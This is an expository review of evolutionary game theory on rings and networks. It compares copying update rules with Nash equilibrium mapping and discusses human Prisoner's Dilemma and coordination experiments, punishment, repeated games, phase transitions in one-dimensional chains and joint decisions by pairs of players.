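A player's fitness is 1 − s plus s times the total payoff from both neighbours, where s is the strength of selection. On a ring, a single mutant's descendants form one unbroken cluster, so the number of mutants changes only at the cluster's two borders. This makes it possible to calculate the probability that the descendants take over. Ohtsuki and Nowak count a strategy as favoured if a single mutant using it has a higher chance of taking over than the neutral probability of 1/N, and a single mutant using the other strategy has a lower chance.

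The result is simplest for the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives up K so that the other player gains B. Under death–birth, an empty place at the border always has one cooperator and one defector competing for it. Whether the player who died was a cooperator or a defector, the competing cooperator has exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the competing defector. The cooperator therefore receives B more, but pays K twice, once for each neighbour. Cooperation wins if

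B > 2K.

Under birth–death, the border moves only when one of the two players beside it reproduces across it. The cooperator there earns B − 2K and the defector earns B, so cooperation loses however large B is. Under imitation, the player at the border also considers its own payoff, which favours defectors, and cooperation needs B > 4K.

These thresholds are for weak selection and a large ring. On a ring of N players, the threshold for B/K is 2 + 4/(N − 4) under death–birth updating and 4 + 18/(N − 6) under imitation. The thresholds are 2.04 and 4.19 with 100 players, and 2.67 and 8.5 with 10 players.

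The calculation works for any payoff table. When two neighbours compete for a place under weak selection, one of them wins with a probability of about 1/2 plus s/4 times its payoff advantage over the other. If the user of the second strategy at the border dies, the competitors earn a + b and 2d. If the user of the first strategy dies, they earn 2a and c + d. Subtracting the chance that the cluster shrinks from the chance that it grows gives

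(s/4) × (3a + b − c − 3d),

so death–birth favours the first strategy if 3a + b > c + 3d. The condition is a + b > c + d under birth–death and 5a + 3b > 3c + 5d under imitation.

Rewriting the three conditions with the field h and Galam and Walliser's term k, which measures how a player's choice affects the neighbour, shows what they have in common. The first strategy is favoured if

- h > 0 under birth–death,
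- h + k/4 > 0 under imitation, and
- h + k/2 > 0 under death–birth.

Aggregate selection, which weights whole populations by total payoff, gives the first strategy a majority if h + k > 0. Death–birth updating on a ring is thus halfway between a player's own interest and the interest of the whole population. Nash equilibrium mapping removes k before making any forecast, so it leaves out the quantity that allows cooperators to spread.

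### Copying compared with the mapping

The table sets the mapping's forecast at β = 1 beside the strategy that weak selection favours on a large ring.

| Game | Mapping, share using the first strategy | Birth–death | Imitation | Death–birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (r = 1, K = 4) | 27% provide | Free ride | Free ride | Provide |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1) | 28% cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
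| Prisoner's Dilemma (10, 1, 11, 2) | 27% cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Hawk–Dove (v = 3, w = 4) | 54% hawks | Hawk | Dove | Dove |
| Stag hunt (4, 0, 3, 3) | 2% hunt stag | Hare | Hare | Neither |
| Coordination (10, 1, 9, 3) | 13% use the better convention | Worse convention | Better convention | Better convention |

Birth–death always agrees with the mapping about the majority, since both depend on the sign of h. The other two rules can reverse the majority. Ohtsuki and Nowak use the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 1, 11 and 2 as an example. A cooperator in this game loses 1 and gives the neighbour 9, and the Darwinian selection calculation gives the same 27% as the mapping. They also use the coordination game, in which both players do better if they both choose the first strategy. The second strategy is risk-dominant, however, so logit players on a ring end up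 playing the second as noise vanishes.

The contrast is sharper when the size of the benefit changes. Suppose cooperating costs 1 and gives the neighbour either 1.5 or 3. The mapping predicts 27% cooperators in both cases. On a death–birth ring of 100 players with s = 0.001, however, raising the benefit from 1.5 to 3 increases a lone cooperator's chance of taking over from 0.97% to 1.05% and reduces a lone defector's chance from 1.03% to 0.95%.

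These small differences become decisive on a long ring. With 10,000 players, the same s, very rare mutations and a benefit of 3, the ring spends more than 20,000 times as long with everybody cooperating as with everybody defecting. If the benefit is 1.5 instead, it spends about 150 times as long with everybody defecting as with everybody cooperating. Under the mapping, noise maintains a permanent minority of cooperators, whereas under copying with rare mutation the population is nearly always uniform.

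Adami and Hintze conclude that cooperation does not evolve on a chain. This is correct for birth–death updating, but not for death–birth updating when B is more than twice K. Their formula for "Darwinian" selection on a chain does not specify how players replace one another, as it would have to.

Clusters help cooperation only if cooperators' benefits go to their neighbours. Ohtsuki and Nowak also studied a ring where players still replace their neighbours but play the game with the entire population. Under weak selection, all three update rules then lead to the one-third rule of well-mixed populations, and selection never favours cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

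### From the ring to other networks

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, had already derived an approximate rule for networks where each player has z neighbours. Death–birth favours cooperation if

B/K > z.

The reasoning resembles that for the ring. A cooperator competing for an empty place has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a competing defector, but loses K for each of its z neighbours. Imitation favours cooperation only if B/K > z + 2, and birth–death never does. The threshold for imitation rises with z, so the ring, where z = 2, is the easiest case. In a well-mixed population everyone is everyone else's neighbour, so no realistic benefit is large enough.

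The result is exact on the ring. For other networks it comes from pair approximation, which tracks how often each combination of strategies occurs in neighbouring pairs and ignores larger patterns. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the result with simulations on lattices, random networks and scale-free networks, where a few players have very many neighbours and z is an average. The result assumes weak selection and a population much larger than z. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* adds the condition that mutation is low.

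For a general payoff table, the number 3 in the ring's condition becomes (z + 1)/(z − 1) when each player has z neighbours. With four neighbours, death–birth updating favours cooperation if 5a/3 + b > c + 5d/3. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 meets the condition on the ring but not with four neighbours, since 5 is less than 6.67.

Clusters can also harm cooperation. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that this often happens on lattices in the snowdrift game, which has the same incentives as Hawk–Dove. It can also happen on a ring if each player looks at a random neighbour and copies it if it has earned more. With v = 3 and w = 4, a hawk at the border between hawks and doves earns −4 + 3 = −1, and the dove beside it earns −3. The doves copy the hawks until no doves are left, although everybody then loses 4 in every game. A well-mixed population with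 the same payoffs would keep 25% doves, because a rare dove loses less than the hawks, who mostly fight one another. On the ring, a rare dove compares itself with neighbouring hawks, each of which has gained 3 from playing against it.

With v = 1, the border hawk earns −3 and the border dove −1, so groups of hawks shrink to one or two players. Doves then make up nearly the whole ring, compared with 75% of a well-mixed population. Local copying can therefore raise or lower cooperation in the same game, depending on the size of the prize.

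In *Convergence Analysis and Strategy Control of Evolutionary Games with Imitation Rule*, Chen and Yu (2023) studied players on a two-dimensional grid who each have four neighbours and copy only those who have earned more. They proved that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the players eventually stop changing strategy. If neighbouring cooperators and defectors can never earn the same amount, all players end up with the same strategy, and payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 meet this condition. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player who always defects can convert the whole grid to defection, but converting it to cooperation takes at least four players who always cooperate.

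### Which patterns protect cooperators?

When players always copy their most successful neighbour, the survival of cooperation can depend on a few small shapes. *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) compared a square lattice that included diagonal neighbours with a random network. Both had 10,000 players with eight neighbours each. The payoffs were a = 1 and b = d = 0, with a temptation c between 1 and 2. Half of the players cooperated at first, and each simulation ran for 100 rounds, with 1,000 runs for each value of c.

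| Temptation c | Cooperators on the lattice | Temptation c | Cooperators on the random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 43% | 1.10 | 92% |
| 1.65 | 21% | 1.45 | 19% |
| 1.67 | 0.02% | 1.55 and above | about 0.1% |

On the lattice, the cooperators that remain at high temptation form solid rectangles of at least 3 × 3 players. The player in the centre of a 3 × 3 block has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8. Those in the middle of a side earn 5, those at the corners earn 3, and the best-placed defector outside earns 3c. If c is below 5/3, the mid-side players earn more than that defector, so their defecting neighbours copy them and the block grows. Between 5/3 and 8/3, the block stops growing but survives, because every member has the centre player as a neighbour and no nearby player earns more.

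Cooperation nearly vanishes from the lattice around c = 5/3, although such blocks can still survive there. Segovia-Martin attributes the collapse to instability in the smaller patterns that sustain most of the cooperation just below this point. Above it, cooperation depends on how often a complete block forms by chance.

A random network has few tightly connected groups, so it has no blocks. The surviving pattern is usually a star, with one cooperator surrounded by eight others. The outer players earn 1 each, less than many defectors, but they keep copying the central cooperator, who earns 8.

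These patterns depend on players making no mistakes. If the centre of a 3 × 3 block tried defecting for one round, it would earn 8c, more than any player nearby, and all eight of its neighbours would copy it. How long such blocks would last among people therefore depends on how often people depart from copying. The payoffs also favour cooperation, since a player facing a defector loses nothing by cooperating.

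### Do people copy successful neighbours?

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, had 400 students play a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Each group of 16 occupied a virtual 4 × 4 grid whose opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. The payoffs per game were a = 30 cents, b = 0, c = 40 cents and d = 10 cents. After each of the 25 rounds, players saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, and ten were reshuffled every round.

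At the start, 62% of decisions matched the rule of copying the most successful player in the neighbourhood, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers reproduced the course of cooperation with a model in which about three quarters of early choices were random and the rest copied the best neighbour. The share of decisions that did not match the rule fell by about 4% per round, from 38% to about 15% by the end.

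The clearest evidence against pure copying comes from players whose neighbours all made the same choice as they did. They had no different choice to copy, yet defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time, and cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time. The second figure is based on only 45 decisions. Changes this frequent would quickly destroy the blocks in Segovia-Martin's simulations.

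Players were more likely to adopt the other strategy if a neighbour using it had earned more, with a fitted payoff sensitivity of β = 1.20. With payoffs in euros, a player would have a 65% probability of copying a neighbour who had earned 50 cents more. This value can't be used in the mapping because it measures the response to a neighbour's success, whereas β in the mapping measures the response to what the player would gain by switching.

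Keeping the same neighbours did not help cooperation. Cooperation began at 70.0% in the fixed groups and 70.6% in the reshuffled ones, then declined in both without a lasting difference. The death–birth rule would not have predicted a benefit, because cooperating cost 10 cents and gave the neighbour 30, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3. With four neighbours, the ratio must exceed 4 in a large population and 7 in a group of 16. The experiment shows that people explore far more than in most copying models, but it does not test whether clusters help when the benefit is large enough. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same decisions and found that players revised their choices in the same way whether or not their neighbours changed.

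In a much larger experiment, people showed no sign of responding to their neighbours' earnings. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports on 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish schools. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. A player earned 7 for cooperating with a cooperator, 10 for defecting against one, and nothing against a defector. The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 rounds with neighbours who changed each time.

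Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30%, and the decline was almost the same in both networks. Simulations in which players copy successful neighbours had predicted high cooperation with these payoffs, especially on the uneven network. The lattice also meets the death–birth condition for four neighbours, because 5 × 7/3 is about 11.7, which is more than 10. Unlike the smaller experiment, this one therefore gives evidence against copying as a description of how people play.

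The students' next choices depended on how many neighbours had cooperated and on their own last choice, not on the payoff differences they saw. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too, whereas those who had just defected responded little or not at all. The researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, had used a model of such players to predict that the shape of the network would make no difference.

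Neither copying nor logit response fits this behaviour well. A logit player in this game would become less willing to cooperate as more neighbours cooperated, because defecting gains 3 against each cooperator and nothing against a defector. Most of the students who had just cooperated became more willing instead. But they played with the same people for about 50 rounds, which gave them a reason to reward cooperation that a one-shot model leaves out.

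Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested the rule for B/K directly in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* and got a more favourable result. Cooperation stayed high when B/K exceeded the number of neighbours, and declined when the ratio was lower or when the experimenters reshuffled the players. This shows that fixed neighbours can support cooperation among people, but not that people copy success. Conditional cooperators might also need a large benefit to keep cooperating, and would also do worse if their partners kept changing. *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, which reports a later lattice experiment, still found "little to no evidence" in earlier work that people imitate more successful opponents.

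### How people make mistakes in coordination games

Logit response describes behaviour better in games where players want to match. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, found that 96% of decisions in a laboratory network were best replies to what the neighbours had just done. Deviations were rarer when they reduced the player's payoff more, as logit response requires. They also depended on what players had recently earned, which suggests some trial and error. Some people deviated more than others.

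Rare mistakes can decide the outcome for a whole group. In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing (2020) placed 20 players on a circle, each connected to the two nearest players on each side. Each player chose red or blue and earned 1 for every neighbour with the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing their own preferred colour. Half of each player's neighbours preferred red and half preferred blue. If everybody starts with their preferred colour and the bonus is 1, keeping it earns 3 and switching earns 2, so nobody switches.

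If a third neighbour mistakenly takes the other colour, a player earns 2 by keeping the favourite and 3 by switching. The player switches, which can give the next player the same reason to switch, and two mistakes are enough to convert the whole circle. With a bonus of 3, keeping the favourite would still earn 4, so the mistakes don't spread. Again, 96% of choices were best replies, but a model without mistakes failed to predict the group outcomes. Adding random mistakes improved the predictions considerably.

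Mäs and Helbing deliberately limited what players knew about one another and about the network so that they would use best replies. The 96% figure is therefore not evidence that people generally prefer best replies to copying. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, players saw what their neighbours earned and could copy the successful ones.

Results from other coordination experiments differ on the form of the mistakes. In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) also found mostly best replies in a large population. Mistakes depended on what the best reply would have earned, but not on what the mistaken choice would earn. Under logit response, both should matter equally because only the difference between them counts. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) found that players did not follow a pure best-reply rule.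 Tightly knit groups also did not reach the better convention more often, although standard simulations had predicted they would. The simulations matched the experiment only after the researchers replaced the assumed rule with the one their subjects had used.

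## How do punishment, repetition and joint decisions change the forecasts?

In the games so far, free riders go unpunished, players choose only once, and each player decides alone. Changing any of these conditions can give players a reason to cooperate.

### A fine from outside

Benjamin and Sarkar add a fine to the two-player public goods game. Every free rider loses f, whatever the other player does, so the payoffs become a = 2r, b = r − K/2, c = r + K/2 − f and d = −f. The gain from providing rises from r − K/2 to r − K/2 + f. J is still zero, and the mapping gives

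m = tanh(β(2r − K + 2f)/4).

The majority now switches to providing at r = K/2 − f, so each unit of fine lowers the required reward by one unit. The table shows the fine's effect for K = 4, r = 1 and β = 5.

| Fine f | Gain from providing | Providers | Average payoff after fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 7.6% | −0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 99.3% | 1.97 |

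A small fine leaves the players worse off than no fine, because most of them still free ride and now pay for it.

The Darwinian selection calculation gives the same shares because the fine preserves a + d = b + c, the condition for agreement in *Nash equilibrium mapping vs Hamiltonian dynamics vs Darwinian evolution*. Benjamin and Sarkar instead attribute to Adami and Hintze's approach the formula m = −tanh(β(r + f/2)), in which a heavier fine increases free riding. That formula repeats two errors from the faulty Prisoner's Dilemma result, the summed payoffs and the missing minus sign, so it does not show how Darwinian selection itself responds to a fine.

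No player in this game gives up any payoff to catch free riders or decides whether to punish them. The fine works like a tax, and the model doesn't explain why anyone would enforce it.

### Players who punish each other

Adami and Hintze let the players do the punishing. Cooperation in their three-player public goods game requires a multiplier g of at least 3, which they think is unlikely in nature, and they wanted to know whether punishment could lower this threshold. Their model has four strategies:

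| Strategy | Contributes to the pot | Punishes defecting neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Yes | No |
| Defector | No | No |
| Moralist | Yes | Yes |
| Immoralist | No | Yes |

A player who doesn't contribute loses f/2 for each neighbour who punishes. A punisher loses γ/2 for each neighbour who doesn't contribute. A defector between two moralists therefore loses f, and a moralist between two defectors loses γ by punishing them.

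With m as the share of players who contribute minus the share who don't, the Darwinian selection calculation gives

m = (1 − D)/(1 + D), where D = cosh²(βf/4) × exp(−β(g/3 + f/2 − 1)).

D is the odds that a player does not contribute. It depends on the fine f but not on the punisher's cost γ. Moralists and immoralists with the same neighbours incur the same cost, which reduces both their weights by the same factor and so cancels out of the odds.

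The majority changes where D = 1. Since cosh²(βf/4) × exp(−βf/2) equals ((1 + exp(−βf/2))/2)², this happens at

g = 3 × [1 − (2/β) × ln(2/(1 + exp(−βf/2)))].

At β = 5, a fine of 1 lowers the threshold from 3 to 2.26, but doubling the fine lowers it only to 2.18. The threshold never falls below 3(1 − 2 ln 2/β), which is about 2.17 at β = 5, however large the fine.

The limit arises because the calculation weights each arrangement by the focal player's payoff alone, which makes a defector's neighbours unlikely to be punishers. At β = 5, 8% of a defector's neighbours punish if the fine is 1, but only 0.7% do if it is 2. Doubling the fine each punisher imposes therefore lowers the average fine a defector pays from 0.08 to 0.01. Ralegankar had criticised the method for ignoring the neighbour's own choice, and here that omission protects defectors from punishment.

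A very large fine still has some effect because it rules out most of the arrangements open to a defector. Two neighbours can punish or not punish in four combinations. All four have equal weight for a contributor, but only the one without punishers keeps any weight for a defector. The fine can therefore multiply the odds of contributing by at most four, which explains the 2 ln 2 in the formula, since ln 4 = 2 ln 2.

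The same bias keeps the predicted share of punishers high however much they lose by punishing. With g = 2 and β = 5, at least 48% of players punish even if γ is very large, because the calculation places punishers next to contributors, who don't need punishing.

### Does the cost of punishing really not matter?

Adami and Hintze tested the formula with their earlier ring simulation, changed so that a player who gets a turn compares its strategy with one of the other three, chosen at random. They tried three fines at β = 5 and reported that larger fines lowered the threshold, that the cost of punishing did not affect it, and that the formula fitted the simulations remarkably well.

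If the program follows that description, the cost should matter. Two cases have exact solutions:

- **Punishing is free (γ = 0).** Players have no reason to prefer punishing or not punishing, so half of a defector's neighbours punish on average. The expected fine is f/2, and the majority changes at g = 3(1 − f/2).
- **Punishing costs as much as the fine (γ = f).** A player who starts contributing saves f/2 for each punishing neighbour and saves that neighbour the same amount. The game therefore has a potential, and Boltzmann weights apply. Each player contributes a factor of 2exp(β(g/3 − 1)) to the weight of a ring where everybody contributes, and 1 + exp(−βf) to that of a ring where nobody does. The majority changes where these factors are equal.

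The table gives the thresholds for g at β = 5.

| Fine f | Adami and Hintze's formula, any γ | Simulated rule, γ = 0 | Simulated rule, γ = f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | 2.47 | 2.25 | 2.63 |
| 1 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 0 | 2.58 |

With a fine of 0.2, the three thresholds differ by less than 0.1, which is the step between the simulated values of g, so the formula could fit well. With a fine of 1, the cost of punishing moves the threshold by more than 1. Punishers surrounded by defectors lose the most, so they tend to stop punishing where punishment is most needed.

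In earlier simulations, the value of g at which a population switched depended on whether g was rising or falling. Adami and Hintze also say that their model explains this hysteresis, but it cannot, because their formula gives a single value of m for each g.

### Repeated games

Repetition lets players punish a defector by refusing to cooperate later. Tah and Benjamin (2024), in *Selection pressure/Noise driven cooperative behaviour in the thermodynamic limit of repeated games*, apply the mapping to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Players no longer choose a single move but a rule for the whole game:

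- **Always defect** never cooperates.
- **Tit-for-tat** cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.
- **GRIM** cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever.
- **GRIM\*** is GRIM with a planned defection in the last round.
- **Win-stay-lose-shift** repeats a move that paid well and changes one that paid badly.

Each forecast allows only two of these strategies, so the repeated game reduces to an ordinary two-by-two table. Each round counts δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. Tah and Benjamin interpret n = 1/(1 − δ) as the number of rounds, which gives 10 rounds for δ = 0.9 and 100 for δ = 0.99. With a, b, c and d as the payoffs of a single round, the table for tit-for-tat and always defect is:

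| | Other player uses tit-for-tat | Other player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | na | b + (n − 1)d |
| **Always defect** | c + (n − 1)d | nd |

For a = 3, b = 0, c = 5, d = 1 and ten rounds, the corresponding total payoffs are 30, 9, 14 and 10. Tit-for-tat earns 16 more than always defect against a tit-for-tat player and 1 less against a player who always defects, so repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. GRIM gives the same table because it and tit-for-tat respond the same way to a player who always defects.

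The next table shows all the pairs for 100 rounds. For the two pairs with win-stay-lose-shift, payoffs count from the fourth round because everybody cooperates in the first three.

| First / second strategy | First against first | First against second | Second against first | Second against second | J | h | First strategy's share, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat or GRIM / always defect | 300 | 99 | 104 | 100 | 49.3 | 48.8 | Nearly 100% |
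| GRIM / GRIM\* | 300 | 297 | 302 | 298 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 28% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift / tit-for-tat | 298 | 201.7 | 198.3 | 300 | 49.5 | 0.3 | Nearly 100% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift / GRIM | 298 | 54.7 | 296.0 | 300 | 61.8 | −60.8 | Nearly 0% |

GRIM and GRIM\* differ only in the last round. Subtracting the shared earnings of the earlier rounds leaves the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so the number of rounds has no effect and the forecast is 28%, as in the one-shot game. Tah and Benjamin say that everybody plays GRIM\* when noise vanishes, whatever the reward a. But under their formula, the share of GRIM players approaches one half in that limit when a is below 2, because the formula gives the coupling double weight.

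The results for win-stay-lose-shift depend on the added assumption that these players try defecting in the fourth round to see whether it gives a higher payoff. Without this experiment, all players in the last two rows would cooperate forever and earn the same. When two win-stay-lose-shift players meet, they defect together once and then resume cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, the experiment starts a repeating cycle of payoffs c, d and b. GRIM responds to it by defecting forever, so the win-stay-lose-shift player earns c once and then alternates between d and b.

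### Is there a jump?

Tah and Benjamin report that noise drives a "first-order" phase transition, meaning a jump in m, when tit-for-tat or GRIM plays against always defect and when win-stay-lose-shift plays against tit-for-tat. Their formula fits only the description they give elsewhere in the paper, where the change in the infinite-player game is smooth and the jump occurs in the limit of no noise.

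Cuesta and Sánchez explain why in *General non-existence theorem for phase transitions in one-dimensional systems*. If a chain has finitely many strategies and short-range interactions, the entries of its transfer matrix are exponentials, which are positive whenever payoffs and β are finite. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with positive entries never equals another eigenvalue. A jump in m would require these eigenvalues to cross, so the largest eigenvalue and m both change smoothly with the payoffs and β.

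Eigenvalues can cross if some arrangements are forbidden. Cuesta and Sánchez give the example of a zipper whose links can open only in order, starting from one end. Opening a link out of order would take infinite energy, which puts zeros in the transfer matrix. If each open link can point in several directions, the zipper has a true phase transition. A comparable game would need an infinitely bad payoff, and none of the repeated games has one.

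What looks like a jump is a very steep curve. For tit-for-tat against always defect,

h = [n(a − d) − (c − b)]/4.

With ten rounds, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, h is zero at a = 1.5, where J is 0.5. The forecast shares of tit-for-tat players near that point are:

| Reward a | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 31% | 0.07% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.6 | 87% | over 99.99% |

At β = 5, the share climbs from 10% to 90% while the reward rises by only 0.0014, which would look like a vertical line on most graphs. The climb is still smooth, because the eigenvalues at a = 1.5 are close but not equal (12.26 and 12.10). With 100 rounds, it is about ten times as steep, because more rounds raise the total at stake, much as a higher β would. *A conjecture on the relationship between critical residual entropy and finite temperature* (2018) discusses "pseudo-transitions" in other one-dimensional models, where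 the underlying function also stays smooth.

Noise doesn't drive the change either, because the sign of h decides the majority and doesn't depend on β. Tah and Benjamin connect the jump with strategies that do not severely punish a single defection, but GRIM gives the same curve as tit-for-tat even though it punishes one defection forever.

Tah and Benjamin's critical values mix two thresholds. Tit-for-tat becomes an equilibrium when δ exceeds (c − a)/(c − d), and becomes risk-dominant when h exceeds zero. At δ = 0.9, the first condition requires a reward a above 1.4 and the second requires one above 1.5. At a = 3, they require δ above 0.5 and 0.6. Tah and Benjamin report a critical reward of 1.4, from the equilibrium condition, and a critical δ of 0.6, from the risk-dominance condition. They say that the infinite game has the same critical values as the two-player game. They also write that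 always defect stops being an equilibrium once tit-for-tat becomes one, but it always remains an equilibrium, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses d − b in the first round and never recovers it.

The mapping selects tit-for-tat because it is risk-dominant. The mapping gives the field too little weight, but this does not affect the selection because players in this game want to match each other's strategy. Under replicator dynamics, a well-mixed population can instead keep defecting. With ten rounds and a = 3, tit-for-tat spreads only if at least one player in 17 uses it at the start.

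For win-stay-lose-shift against tit-for-tat, the apparent jump has a different cause, which is that J changes sign. With 100 rounds, J is negative below a reward of about 2.0 and positive above it, while h is positive on both sides. Below 2.0, players want to differ from their neighbours, so the strategies alternate along the chain and m is close to zero. Above 2.0, players want to match, and nearly everybody plays win-stay-lose-shift. At β = 1, that strategy's share rises from 50% at a = 1.9 to 68% at 2.0 and almost 100% at 2.1. Tah and Benjamin interpret the even split below 2.0 as random choice, but in the mapping's chain almost every player chooses the opposite strategy to both neighbours.

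For this pair, they report that the mapping predicts tit-for-tat at rewards above 4, while the players in their simulation choose win-stay-lose-shift. They suggest that the cause may be their assumptions about the fourth round or too few updates. By their formula, h becomes negative only above a reward of 4.35. Even at a reward of 5, h is −0.16 while J is 149, so the advantage that decides the mapping's forecast is about a thousandth of the incentive to match. A simulation of 1,000 players with about 1,000 updates each is a poor test of such a small difference.

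### Two players who decide together

Under the rules so far, two defectors can never agree to cooperate. Das Bairagya and colleagues add this possibility to the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives up K so that the other player gains B. Their motivating examples include birds that harass a predator together, which brings immediate benefits no bird could get alone.

Players on a ring play with both neighbours. At each step, one player is picked at random. With probability 1 − p, that player revises alone and defects, which is always the best reply. With probability p, the player forms a temporary pair with a random neighbour. The pair changes its choices only if neither member loses and at least one gains. If several changes qualify, the pair picks one at random.

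Suppose two adjacent defectors consider cooperating. Each would gain B from the other and pay K for each of two neighbours, so each player's payoff would change by

B − 2K,

whatever the players on either side are doing. They agree if B > 2K. If B < 2K, two adjacent cooperators both gain by agreeing to defect. A cooperator and a defector never agree on a change, because every alternative would leave the defector worse off.

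The simulations used 100 players, half of them cooperators at first, with 500 runs of 10,000 steps for each combination of B and p. When B was at most 2K and players sometimes revised alone, every run ended in universal defection. When B was above 2K, any positive p kept some cooperators in the population. To estimate how many, Das Bairagya and colleagues use pair approximation. For an infinite ring, it gives a share of cooperators of

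x = [7p + 2 − √(4 + 12p − 15p²)] / [2(4p + 1)].

| Probability of a joint decision, p | Cooperators when B > 2K |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 73% |
| Approaching 100% | Approaching 80% |

The estimates stay within one standard deviation of the simulated averages. The share of cooperators does not approach 100% because a defector between two cooperators has no reason to agree to a joint decision. Treating neighbours as independent would miss these isolated defectors and predict a share approaching 100%.

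In this model, a cooperator who revises alone still gains 2K by defecting and always does so. Pairs of defectors keep switching to cooperation while individual cooperators keep defecting, and the share of cooperators settles where the two flows balance. The population is therefore not in a Nash equilibrium, even though nobody chooses at random between better and worse payoffs.

When two players decide together, the outcome depends on the benefit B, which does not affect the mapping's forecast. Each player cooperates only if the other does, so the benefit to the neighbour becomes part of the player's own incentive. Once B exceeds 2K, raising it further has no effect, because the players consider only whether a change makes them better off, not by how much.

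In this model, for a fixed p between 0 and 1, the share of cooperators jumps from zero to a positive value as B passes 2K. The theorem on chains does not rule this out, because it concerns Boltzmann weights with some noise, whereas these players never accept a loss. If they sometimes made mistakes, and made them more often when little was at stake, the jump would presumably become a steep but continuous curve.

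Death–birth copying on a large ring has the same threshold of 2K, but it relies on existing clusters of cooperators, while a joint decision creates two neighbouring cooperators at once. On other networks, two adjacent defectors both gain from cooperating if B exceeds K times the larger of their two neighbour counts. Pairs can therefore start cooperating most easily in sparse networks.

Larger groups can lower the threshold. If every member has z neighbours, of whom at least y belong to the group, the members gain from cooperating together when B/K exceeds z/y. On a square grid, a pair needs a ratio above 4, but a two-by-two block needs a ratio above only 2, since each member has two neighbours inside it. If the whole ring could decide together, its members would gain from cooperating whenever B exceeds K.

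In the model, players lose no payoff by reaching such agreements, and partners always carry out the joint change they have chosen. Das Bairagya and colleagues note that real partners might lie about their intentions, and that if collaborating lowered players' payoffs, cooperation could survive in a narrower range of conditions or not at all.
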